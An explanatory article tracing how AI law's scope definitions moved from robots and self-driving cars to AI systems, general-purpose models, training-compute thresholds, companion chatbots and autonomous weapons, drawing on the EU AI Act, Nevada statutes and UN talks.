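# What AI laws regulate: how the legal definition moved from robots to AI systems, general-purpose models and compute thresholds

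## What a legal definition of AI decides

Artificial intelligence (AI) law consists of the statutes, regulations and treaties that govern how people make, sell and use AI. Each of these texts needs a *scope definition*, the clause that sets which things, people or acts it applies to. That clause has been hard to write for AI because the term covers programs that pose very different risks, such as those that play chess, write prose and diagnose eye disease. Lawmakers have changed the scope several times. Around 2014 they mostly had robots and self-driving cars in mind. By 2026 they had also written rules for automated decisions, "AI systems", general-purpose models, models trained with more than a set amount of computation, the companies that build such models, and chatbots that people treat as companions.

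In 2015, regulators had no definition of AI to work with. The legal scholar Gary Lea warned that year, in the World Economic Forum's *Why we need a legal definition of artificial intelligence*, that laws "simply will not operate without one". Lea liked the definition AI researchers already used, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but doubted that a regulator could apply it as it stood, since testing and certification would mean splitting intelligence into many smaller abilities.

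### How a scope definition works

A law's scope depends on two sentences that readers easily confuse. One states what the law applies to ("this regulation applies to AI systems"), and the other, usually some pages away, defines the term ("AI system means..."). *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) distinguishes them because a legislature can define AI well and still be wrong to base a law on that definition. The paper also splits scope into four questions: what the law regulates, whom, where and from when.

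The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets out whom it covers, when its rules start and what counts as an AI system. Under Article 2, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces in its amended form, the Act applies to any company that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It can also apply to a foreign company whose system never enters the EU, if someone uses the system's output there. The rules take effect in stages, the last in August 2028. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions.

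A clause like this can be *over-inclusive*, covering things the rule was not meant for, or *under-inclusive*, missing things it was meant for. Suppose a restaurant owner who wants a quiet dining room hangs up a sign that reads "No dogs". The sign is over-inclusive because it keeps out a sleeping guide dog, and under-inclusive because it lets in a screaming parrot. A sign that reads "No annoying animals" would fix both errors in theory, but a waiter would have to judge every animal at the door, and customers could not know in advance whether they would get in.

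Definitions of AI can also cover too much or too little. Schuett, whose six tests for a legal definition begin with these two errors, points to definitions that cover any system whose outputs influence its environment in pursuit of goals set by people. These definitions include game-playing programs, which hardly anyone thinks need regulating. A definition that requires a system to *achieve* its goals would be too narrow. It would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, even though that failure is what makes the car dangerous.

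Whether a clause is too wide or too narrow depends on the law's purpose. A clause that covers game-playing programs is too wide for a law meant to prevent injuries, but appropriate for one that requires a ministry to count its spending on AI.

### How a risk drops out of a regulator's sight

The legal definition of AI is sometimes to blame when a regulator fails to notice a danger. But a regulator can miss a danger in three ways, and only one of them involves the law's main scope clause.

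The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes, nor to systems built solely for scientific research. If an army's targeting software misidentifies people, the authorities that enforce the AI Act have no role. Other authorities may still have a role when a product falls outside the act, because the act leaves in place other EU laws, such as those on product safety and consumer protection.

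*A system can meet the definition without triggering any duty.* The AI Act sorts systems by risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview says most of them pose "limited to no risk". A diagram in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) labels the lowest risk level "not regulated". A spam filter can therefore meet every element of the definition of an AI system while its maker has no duties because of its risk. A system can also be free of duties because the rules for it have not started. Software that sorts job applications is on the act's high-risk list, but the act has been amended, and the rules for that list now start only on 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. Until the rules start, the high-risk duties don't apply to CV-sorting software, even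 if it is biased.

*Nobody has to report.* A company may have real duties and still no obligation to tell anyone when something goes wrong. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe such a case. Providers of these broadly capable models must keep technical documentation, but they hand it to the authorities on request. The duty to report serious incidents falls only on providers of models with "systemic risk", the act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. So if a less capable model causes harm, the regulator may have every power it needs and no idea that it should use them. (Providers of high-risk systems have a separate reporting duty, which may catch some of these cases.)

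Even a duty to report depends on a definition. Under Article 3, a "serious incident" must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. If an engineer stops a malfunction a minute before it disables a power grid, none of these has happened, and the company does not have to report the near miss under this definition.

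Each gap needs a different fix. A legislature can widen the scope clause, attach a duty to things it already covers, or require someone to report. Widening the scope clause will not address a risk that was already within it.

### Terms from EU lawmaking

Much of the drafting history in later sections is European and uses two EU legal terms. An EU law opens with *recitals*, numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for it. The *operative provisions*, its articles, follow and create the duties. According to guidance accompanying Britain's *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018*, lawyers start from the words of the articles and turn to the recitals when those words are ambiguous.

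Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a model is "general-purpose" if it "displays significant generality"; the article sets no numerical threshold. The only number is in recital 98, which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count. That figure guides interpretation, but reaching it does not by itself give a company legal duties.

The Commission proposes EU laws, and Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then amend them. The two must agree on an identical text (Del Monte, 2021, *Understanding trilogue*). They usually do so in a *trilogue*, a closed negotiation among the three institutions. Parliament sends a committee chair or vice-chair, the member in charge of the file and members from interested political groups, while the Council sends its presidency. The Commission acts as "a mediator of sorts",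 according to The Parliament Magazine. The meetings are informal, and any deal still needs formal approval. A definition can therefore change substantially between the public proposal and the final law without a public debate over each word.

### Models, systems and the people responsible for them

For legal purposes, a chatbot is at least two things. The *AI model* is the trained component. The *AI system* is that model together with the interface and whatever else makes it usable, such as a filter that screens its answers. Recital 97 of the AI Act, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, makes much the same distinction: models are essential components of systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own", and adding a user interface is one way to turn a model into a system.

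The line between AI models and AI systems is not fully settled. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, many of them borrowed from definitions of a system. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model but not an AI model in general. For today's neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the structure that connects them), and that everything else belongs to the system.

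Two cases discussed by Sun and colleagues show why the distinction between a model and a system matters. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It held them at fault, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because system-level components they had added had drawn out the behaviour. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, which was a remedy for the system, but Sun and colleagues point out that the disputed data may have remained embedded in the model.

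The law also has to specify who is responsible for each part. In the AI Act, a *provider* develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. If a software firm sells a CV-sorting tool to a hospital, the firm is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. If the firm built its tool on another company's model, that company is the provider of the model and the firm is the provider of the system. American laws more often call the builder a "developer".

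### Training compute and the FLOP

Capability is hard to measure, and it may be unknown while a model is still in training. Lawmakers who want to single out the most capable models therefore use a *proxy*, something easier to measure that stands in for capability. Speed limits, for example, use speed as a proxy for dangerous driving. In AI law the usual proxy is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

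The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on the kind of number computers use for decimals. FLOP here measures an amount of computation and is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

For many language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and each is counted again every time the model goes through the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model forward takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

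Take a model with one billion parameters and about 17 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²³ FLOP

The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ FLOP of training compute as one indication that a model is general-purpose, alongside the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. This measure takes account of training data as well as the billion parameters in recital 98. Training a model with a hundred billion parameters, instead of a billion, on the same text takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

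A smaller model can use more training compute than a larger one if it is trained on enough data. In the guidelines' worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens uses 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold. Another model has only 600 million parameters but is trained on 36 trillion tokens, which takes 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and puts it above the threshold.

A developer can also calculate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. One image model in the guidelines took 200,000 chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10⁸ chip-seconds. At a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and half utilisation, this again gives about 10²³ FLOP. The Commission accepts either method, with an error of up to 30%.

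The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". A model that only transcribes speech can use 10²⁴ FLOP and meet the indicative test, but the guidelines don't classify it as general-purpose because it can do only one narrow task. A model below the compute threshold can also count as general-purpose if it proves to be broadly capable.

### The definitions by date

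The table lists the main objects of regulation between 2014 and 2026. Some of the texts are binding laws, while others are proposals, standards or recommendations that lawmakers drew on. From 2018, the American and EU entries largely follow the timeline in *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook for people who draft legal definitions. The table also has a row for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The AI Act does not define them, but the European Commission considers that the existing definitions already cover them.

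| Date | Object | Leading text | What brings a thing within scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Robots | Guidelines of the EU-funded RoboLaw project | No general test; separate treatment of cars, surgical robots, prostheses and care robots |
| 2014 | Automated vehicles | Standard J3016 of the engineering body SAE International | How much of the driving the automation performs, on a scale from 0 to 5 |
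| 2016 | Automated decisions | EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects on a person |
| 2017 | "Smart robots" | European Parliament resolution on civil law rules on robotics | Autonomy, adaptive behaviour, a physical body and the absence of biological life |
| 2018 | Artificial intelligence | US defence authorisation act for 2019, section 238(g) | Any of five descriptions, among them learning from data and acting rationally |
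| 2019 | AI systems | Recommendation of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | A machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives |
| 2019 | Automated decision systems | US Algorithmic Accountability Act (a bill, not enacted) | A computational process that makes decisions affecting consumers, or helps people make them |
| 2021 | AI systems | European Commission's proposal for the AI Act | Software built with a technique on an annexed list, producing outputs for human-defined objectives |
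| 2023 | Autonomous weapons | US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised from 2012 | Ability to select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator |
| 2023 | Dual-use foundation models | US Executive Order 14110 (revoked in January 2025) | Broad capability with serious security risks; interim reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models |
| 2024 | AI systems and general-purpose AI models | EU AI Act | For systems, inferring outputs from inputs; for models, significant generality, with systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP |
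| 2025 | Frontier developers | California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| 2025 | Companion chatbots | California's SB 243 | Human-like conversation able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship |
| By 2026 | AI agents | EU AI Act, as the Commission reads it | No separate test; an agent counts if it meets the definition of a system or contains a general-purpose model |
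| 2026 | "Nudification" systems | Amendment to the EU AI Act, Regulation 2026/1744 | Generating non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material |

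## Robots as the object of regulation

Between about 2014 and 2017, much of the legal writing on intelligent machines was about robots. Scholars disagreed about whether the robot made sense as a legal category, and the European Parliament then tried to make it one. A definition based on a machine's body suits questions about injury and compensation, but it is much less useful for dealing with a biased lending program.

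### The case for a robot category

The American legal scholar Ryan Calo makes the fullest case in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015). He defines a robot as a machine that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the world. A laptop with a camera doesn't qualify because it does not act, and a remote-controlled car with a camera doesn't qualify because the person holding the controls does the processing. All three abilities come in degrees, and software can come close to qualifying. Calo imagines a projected figure that talks to visitors and can order them a takeaway on credit, and he thinks it would be rather arbitrary to deny that it acts.

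Robots raise new legal problems, in his view, because of three features: embodiment, emergence and social valence.

Embodiment matters because American law had shielded the software industry from much of the liability for harm that isn't physical. Courts mostly refused to make software companies pay for lost data. Hardly anyone would sue Microsoft because Word froze and destroyed a manuscript. In 1996 Congress also protected websites from liability for much of what their users post. But judges have allowed claims when faulty software physically injures someone. A robot runs on the same kind of code, often written by many people and impossible to test completely, and it can break someone's arm. Calo expects the industry's legal protection to break down as robots spread.

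He uses "emergence" to mean useful behaviour that nobody specifically programmed. He prefers it to "autonomy", which suggests that the machine has intentions. Suppose a delivery robot finds an unexpected way to do its job and badly injures a pedestrian. In a negligence case, the court would ask whether the owner or the maker should have foreseen the risk. That is hard to answer when the machine is sold for its ability to find solutions its makers didn't think of, so the court may be unable to hold anyone responsible for the injury.

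Social valence is people's tendency to treat robots as if they were alive. For example, soldiers have sometimes put themselves in danger to save military robots. The more human a robot looks, the more readily people blame it, rather than its user, for an accident.

In a 2013 paper, the lawyer Neil Richards and the roboticist William Smart offered a shorter definition. They called a robot a "non-biological autonomous agent", meaning a constructed system that shows both physical and mental agency but is not alive. They also warned that the more a robot looks and behaves like a person, the more people may credit it with free will and the less they may hold its designers responsible. They called this mistake the Android Fallacy, and they wanted a definition that could support regulation without encouraging anyone to treat robots as people.

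### Balkin's objection

In *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), Jack Balkin replied to Calo that no technology has essential features for the law to respond to. What seems essential depends on how people use a thing, and they keep finding new uses. In the 1980s, people might have said that a mobile phone's essential feature was making calls away from home. By 2015 the phone was a pocket computer, and calls were no longer its main use.

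Balkin applied the same argument to physical injury. Lawyers find a robot's capacity to injure people striking because courts had already limited liability for purely economic losses, but that law can change. Unpredictable software can also do catastrophic damage without a body, for example when trading algorithms destabilise a securities market. And people can grow attached to software that only speaks, as a man does in the 2013 film *Her*. Balkin therefore refused to draw a sharp line between robots and AI agents and expected the difference to blur.

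He thought the law's main task was to divide rights and duties among the people involved with the machine. He predicted that these people would often be opportunistic. For example, the owner of a creative program would claim the copyright when it wrote something valuable, but call the program unpredictable when it defamed somebody.

Balkin's objection is strong, but Calo's category can still be useful. If the law compensates people for broken bones but not for lost files, a legislature fixing its liability rules has good reason to ask whether a machine can break bones. It has no reason to ask this when its concern is unfair loan decisions.

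### RoboLaw's refusal to define "robot"

The EU-funded RoboLaw project was more practical. Its guidelines for European policymakers, published in September 2014, did not define "robot". The American law professors Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley later defended this choice at length. Andrea Bertolini, a lawyer on the project, gave two reasons for it in Robohub's *RoboLaw* (2014). The word comes from science fiction and has no technical meaning in engineering or law, and he saw no purpose in a definition wide enough to cover a prosthetic hand, a driverless car and a vacuum cleaner.

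The guidelines instead covered driverless vehicles, surgical robots, robotic prostheses and care robots, each in its own chapter. Engineers described the device, the team considered the ethical questions, and lawyers then asked what existing law would encourage people to do. The answers differed by device. Compulsory insurance might be enough for driverless cars, because there would be many owners to insure. Prostheses would sell in small numbers at first and could lead to large and uncertain claims, so insurers might refuse to cover them. If the law then made producers pay for every injury, some would never build the device. Bertolini suggested compensating the victim another way. He thought even legal personhood, of the kind companies have, might work for robot companions.

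The weak point of regulating device by device is that someone has to choose the devices. RoboLaw left out drones and military robots, partly because of its own engineers' expertise. A legislature using this method will also tend to start with the machines it has already heard of.

At an earlier stage, the project did need a definition to decide which laws to survey. According to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research portal, the team used almost the same words as Richards and Smart and added "softbots", software agents with no body. A definition can suit a survey even if it is too wide for a statute.

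### The European Parliament's "smart robot"

The European Parliament tried to define the robot. It can ask the Commission to propose a law, and in January 2015 its Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group to prepare such a request. Mady Delvaux (2016), the member in charge, presented a draft dated 31 May 2016, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. The final text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), followed on 16 February 2017. Neither text was legally binding, but they are still the best record of what European politicians then thought an AI law should be about.

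| Clause | Delvaux's draft, 2016 | European Parliament resolution, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for the Commission to define | Smart autonomous robots | Cyber-physical systems, autonomous systems and smart autonomous robots |
| Autonomy | Gained through sensors or by exchanging data | Unchanged |
| Learning | Optional | Optional |
| Body | "Has a physical support" | "At least a minor physical support" |
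| Adaptation | Adapts its behaviour to its environment | Unchanged |
| Life | No criterion | Absence of life in the biological sense |
| Basis of liability | Strict liability as a rule | Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management" approach |
| Effect of a robot's autonomy | More autonomy means less responsibility for other parties | More autonomy means more responsibility for the robot's trainer |
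| Registration | For advanced robots | EU-wide, where necessary for specific categories |
| EU robotics agency | Commission should create one | Commission should consider one |
| Jobs | Companies report their use of robots; states seriously consider a basic income | Commission monitors job trends and studies the effects on social security |

Both versions required a smart robot to have a body. The word "minor" loosened the test, but Parliament did not explain how far. Nearly all software runs on some physical machine, so a credit-scoring program might be a robot if a server counts as a minor physical support. Otherwise, the program is outside the definition, however much harm it does. The resolution's annex, which set out what the future law should contain, left this unclear. It listed only "the form of the robot's physical support" as something to take into account, and it omitted the new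 criterion about biological life. Parliament had also added "autonomous systems" to the terms it wanted the Commission to define, but it gave criteria only for smart robots.

The changes to the recitals are more striking. Delvaux had warned that AI might surpass human intellect "within the space of a few decades". If people failed to prepare, she wrote, this could threaten their control over their own creation and perhaps the survival of the species. Parliament reduced this to one remark, that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term". It also dropped her request that the Commission update the law once robots became more autonomous than anyone could then reasonably predict. Parliament did add a call for research into long-term risks and a declaration that humans should have control over intelligent machines at all times, but it removed most of the text explaining why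 these were needed.

Two new recitals dealt with harms that don't require a physical robot. In recital H, the European Parliament noted that machine learning makes non-discrimination, due process and transparency harder to ensure. In recital Q, it said that automated and algorithmic decision-making affects the choices of businesses, courts and public authorities, and asked for human control and verification. Parliament also added a paragraph stating that it should always be possible to give the reasons for an AI-assisted decision that substantially affects someone's life. By early 2017, then, Parliament was aware of biased and unexplained decisions, but it addressed them in a resolution whose central definition described a machine with a physical support.

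### Who changed the draft

Some of the new wording came from other committees, whose opinions the European Parliament published with the Legal Affairs Committee's report. The Employment Committee warned that robotics could concentrate wealth and influence "in the hands of a minority", and this became recital K almost word for word. The Environment Committee supplied the passages on ageing, on hackers attacking implants, and on leaving the final decision about an operation to a human surgeon. The Transport Committee contributed the broad description of autonomous transport, which includes ships and drones as well as cars. Parliament's resolution, which concerned civil law, did not include the Civil Liberties Committee's call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

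None of these four committees' opinions contains recital H or Q, but two committees made similar points. The Civil Liberties Committee referred to a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The Employment Committee worried that analysing data gathered at a job interview could lead to discrimination.

Members of the Legal Affairs Committee also proposed amendments. Parltrack's *Activities of Angel DZHAMBAZKI related to 2015/2103(INL)* lists 56 from one of them, a Bulgarian member. Dzhambazki wrote a new recital about machines with the capacity "to think and make decisions independently". Parliament kept it but replaced "think" with "be trained". It did not adopt his proposal that the Commission merely "consider proposing" a definition of smart robots. He also proposed deleting the paragraph on company reporting and a basic income. The final text includes neither, but other members may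 have proposed the same deletion.

### Electronic persons

In the clause that attracted by far the most attention, Delvaux asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" with "specific rights and obligations", including the duty to pay for damage they caused. The European Parliament kept the idea as the last of six options for the Commission to study, but added the words "in the long run" and removed the reference to rights.

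The University of Oxford's *Robots' Legal Personality* (2017) illustrates the case for treating robots as legal persons with the example of a fully autonomous car that causes an accident. Its maker could not fully foresee what the car would do, because the car had learned some of its behaviour. If the law held the car itself liable, the victim would not have to work out which of its programmers, owners and suppliers was at fault. But the car would need assets to pay compensation, so it would probably need the power to own property and make contracts.

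To address this, Delvaux suggested either one compensation fund for all smart robots or a separate fund for each category, with an entry in a public register linking each robot to its fund. Besides compensating victims, the fund could receive investments, donations and payments for the robot's work. This would have partly solved a problem that CORDIS reports from the RoboLaw research. Non-human legal persons such as companies must be registered and have property, and property is the harder of the two to arrange for a robot. Parliament deleted the passage about investments and payments, apparently in some haste. The adopted clause still describes the fund as serving "not only" to guarantee compensation, but gives no other purpose.

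Another problem was that the draft let the people behind a robot limit their liability for property damage, but not for other kinds of damage, to the amount in the robot's fund. A manufacturer that has paid its contribution and owes nothing more has less reason to spend money on preventing the next accident.

Nathalie Nevejans, a French legal scholar, rejected electronic personality in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), a study written for the Legal Affairs Committee. She argued that a company can be a legal person because there are people behind it who act for it, and that nobody would do so for a truly autonomous robot. In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics, including Nevejans, sent the Commission an open letter opposing the idea. They thought the idea was based on an overestimate of what even the most advanced robots could do and was too influenced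 by science fiction. They also argued that a legal status modelled on a human being's would give robots human rights, and that one modelled on a company's would still require people to direct the robot.

These are good objections to electronic persons, but Parliament had asked for much less than the letter might suggest. It wanted a study of the option, and it stated in the same resolution that, for the present, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". The Commission never proposed the status. In October 2020 Parliament concluded, in a resolution on civil liability for AI, that AI systems did not need legal personality.

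### Which risks led to proposals

The most detailed proposals concerned injuries caused by robots, and they could have gone into a law with little change. The European Parliament asked, in the annex to its resolution, for compulsory insurance, a fund for victims whom no insurer covers, a register of advanced robots, and access to source code and data after an accident. It also asked that victims not receive less compensation merely because a machine had hurt them.

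Parliament also wanted minimum professional requirements for surgeons who operate with robots. It suggested that manufacturers of vital implants deposit their designs and source code with an independent body, so that patients could still get repairs and updates if the supplier stopped providing them. It was vaguer about care robots for the elderly, mostly insisting that human contact remain part of care.

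Parliament's text was weaker on jobs than Delvaux's. Delvaux's annex would have made companies disclose how many smart robots they used, how much they saved in social security contributions by replacing people, and how much of their revenue came from robotics and AI. Parliament dropped all of these requirements and asked the Commission to monitor the labour market and support training in digital skills.

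Discrimination, algorithmic decisions, the concentration of wealth and the possibility of AI more capable than people appeared mostly in the resolution's recitals. The body had a few general principles on them, and the annex had no draft rule for any of them. The definition of a robot only partly explains this. Parliament had also decided "to start with civil liability issues", and the liability law it had in mind was the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, which deals with death, injury and damaged property. Even a definition that included AI without a physical body would not have produced a rule on biased lending if the rest of the text had still been about compensation for accidents.

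### What became of the liability rules

The Commission did not propose a robotics law. It eventually addressed liability in two proposals in September 2022, neither of which depended on the word "robot".

One of them became the revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024 as Directive 2024/2853. Like the 1985 directive, it makes producers pay for harm from defective products without proof of negligence. Lawyers had long disputed whether software counted as a product under the old directive. The new one explicitly covers software, whether or not it is built into a machine, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It also covers digital manufacturing files, the designs that 3D printers use to make objects. In 2015, Calo had pointed out that someone injured by a badly designed toothbrush 3D-printed at home might have no product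 liability claim in the United States, because courts there did not generally treat code as a product.

The directive also addresses the difficulty with machines that learn. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. The court can presume a defect, or its connection with the injury, if technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive gave member states until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law, and the rules apply only to products placed on the market after that date.

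The directive largely drops the requirement that a product be physical, but it still covers mainly physical damage. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and lost or corrupted data that they did not use professionally. The recitals state that discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely economic loss are not enough on their own for a claim. Someone refused a loan by a biased program therefore cannot claim under the directive for the refusal alone, even though the program now counts as a product.

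The Commission's other proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped that person. It covered fault-based claims under national law for harm involving an AI system. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The applicant can still sue under equality law, data protection law or ordinary national liability rules, but without the proposed help with evidence.

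## Autonomous vehicles and weapons

Rules for self-driving cars and autonomous weapons mostly defined these machines by whether they could do one particular job, such as driving or choosing a target, without a person, rather than by their physical form.

The argument for defining these systems by their function is that many laws depend on a human doing something at the right moment. Traffic law requires a driver to watch the road, and the law of war requires someone to judge whether a target is lawful before attacking it. When a machine takes over the job, nobody is left to carry out the duty, whether the machine runs a neural network or an older program that follows fixed rules. A definition based on function therefore covers the cases where existing law stops working.

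Such a definition can also last. The US Department of Defense wrote one for weapons in 2012 and kept its central test when it updated the policy in 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes an official who said that not all autonomous weapons would use AI.

### Nevada's three definitions

In 2011 Nevada passed the first American state law on self-driving cars. It defined artificial intelligence as using computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings" (Nevada Revised Statutes, *Artificial intelligence defined*, 2011). The bill that led to the law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that used AI, sensors and GPS coordinates to drive itself.

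Taken alone, that definition of AI covers an enormous range of machines, including ordinary cruise control, which mimics a driver's foot on the accelerator. The bill relied on the words "drive itself" to narrow it, but did not specify how much of the driving a car had to do. In *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars*, Calo called the definition unclear and "even circular". He pointed out that autonomous driving exists on a spectrum, and he doubted that the bill's drafters wanted the state to test and certify a Lexus that could park itself.

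The bill was also too narrow, because a car that navigated by cameras and a stored map, without GPS, would not have met the definition. Calo guessed that press coverage of Google's experimental cars in October 2010 had prompted the bill, because one of the articles was among the state senate's exhibits. If he was right, the definition's list of equipment may simply describe Google's cars.

The legislature revised the definition in 2013. The new test, in Nevada Revised Statutes' *Autonomous technology defined* (2014), is whether technology installed on a vehicle can drive it "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". Excluding driver assistance settled Calo's question about the Lexus, and the clause lists eight examples of excluded features, including emergency braking, adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and parking assistance.

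The exclusion does not apply to an assistance feature that, "alone or in combination with any other system", enables the car to drive without a person's control or monitoring. Adaptive cruise control and lane keeping together can keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead for miles. If the driver still has to watch the road, the combination is outside the definition. The wording supports either reading if the car keeps driving while the driver looks at a phone for ten minutes. The manufacturer would argue that its instructions require attention, while a regulator could argue that the car had driven without any.

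The third version, from 2017, borrowed the levels of driving automation in SAE's J3016 standard. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Nevada Revised Statutes, 2023) shows which of those levels the state's definition covers.

| SAE level | Division of the driving | Nevada since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person drives; the system may warn or briefly intervene | Not an autonomous vehicle |
| 1 | The system steers or controls speed | Not an autonomous vehicle |
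| 2 | The system does both, and a person watches the road throughout | Not an autonomous vehicle |
| 3 | The system does all the driving in set conditions, and a person takes over when it asks | Autonomous; a person must sit ready to take control |
| 4 | The system does all the driving in set conditions and can reach safety without help | Fully autonomous; nobody need be aboard |
| 5 | The system drives wherever a person could | Fully autonomous; nobody need be aboard |

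Nevada's 2017 threshold is close to its 2013 one, because a person has to monitor the road at level 2 but not at level 3. The main change is that a vehicle now qualifies by the level at which its system "is designed to function". That is easier to apply than a test of what the car enables, but it gives the designer more influence over whether the vehicle qualifies. The legislature specified the 30 September 2016 edition of SAE's scale, and a later edition applies only if the state's regulator approves it, so SAE cannot change Nevada law just by revising the scale.

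Classifying a vehicle as autonomous brings both duties and benefits. A company that tests one needs $5 million in insurance or security, but local governments may not tax autonomous vehicles or add requirements. Traffic laws that seem to require a human driver don't apply to a fully autonomous vehicle while its system is driving.

### Driver assistance outside the line

Nevada's 2017 law requires anyone testing an autonomous vehicle to report, within ten business days, a crash that injures someone or causes more than $750 of damage. The requirement does not apply to level 2 cars. It also does not apply to level 4 taxis in ordinary service, because it covers only testing.

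The omission matters because a level 2 system does most of the driving and leaves the person little to do except watch for its mistakes, which people do badly. In May 2016, a year before Nevada adopted the SAE levels, a driver in Florida died when a Tesla on Autopilot, a level 2 system, hit a lorry crossing the road.

The federal road safety agency eventually dealt with some of this risk. In 2021 it ordered manufacturers to report certain crashes involving level 2 systems as well as more automated ones. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because the agency found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. The agency could act because its powers cover safety defects in any motor vehicle, with or without automation.

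Nevada's definition is suited to deciding which cars may travel without a driver, but it is a poor guide to which automated features are dangerous. A state that relied on it for crash data would have learned nothing from these reports about the automation most drivers had.

### Three definitions of an autonomous weapon

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons with excessively harmful or indiscriminate effects. In 2013 its members agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and they held the first in 2014. A formal Group of Governmental Experts replaced these meetings in 2017. Both worked by consensus, so a single state could block any text.

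The United States already had a definition of an autonomous weapon in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012. FAS, a group of American scientists that follows security policy, quoted it at the time as a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". The directive contrasts this with a *semi-autonomous* weapon, which engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the categories depend on the operator's role, not the weapon's sophistication. A "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself to a target a person has chosen, is semi-autonomous.

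US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon systems. It requires both to be tested and to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its exclusions include mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that isn't a weapon system.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) used a similar test to define a broader category. It called selecting and attacking targets the *critical functions* of a weapon, and classed any weapon that could perform them without human intervention as autonomous. By this definition, autonomous weapons already existed, such as warship guns that can be set to shoot down incoming missiles automatically. The term became common in the UN talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists two papers on critical functions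 from the Group's chair that year.

Some governments preferred definitions that no existing weapon met. British military doctrine in 2017 reserved "autonomous" for a system that could understand a commander's broader intent and choose its own way of achieving it. Under China's 2018 paper for the UN talks, a weapon met the definition only if, among other things, people could not stop it once it had started and it could learn and expand its abilities beyond what they expected.

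China's narrow definition has some merit because it keeps familiar defensive weapons out of a treaty about new dangers, and states may agree more readily to ban something they don't own. But armies have little use for a weapon they can't switch off, so a ban on China's terms would have restricted them very little, and a manufacturer could avoid it by adding an off switch.

The table applies three of these definitions, and the one the UN experts agreed on in September 2026, to some examples. The answers follow from the definitions' wording and are not official rulings.

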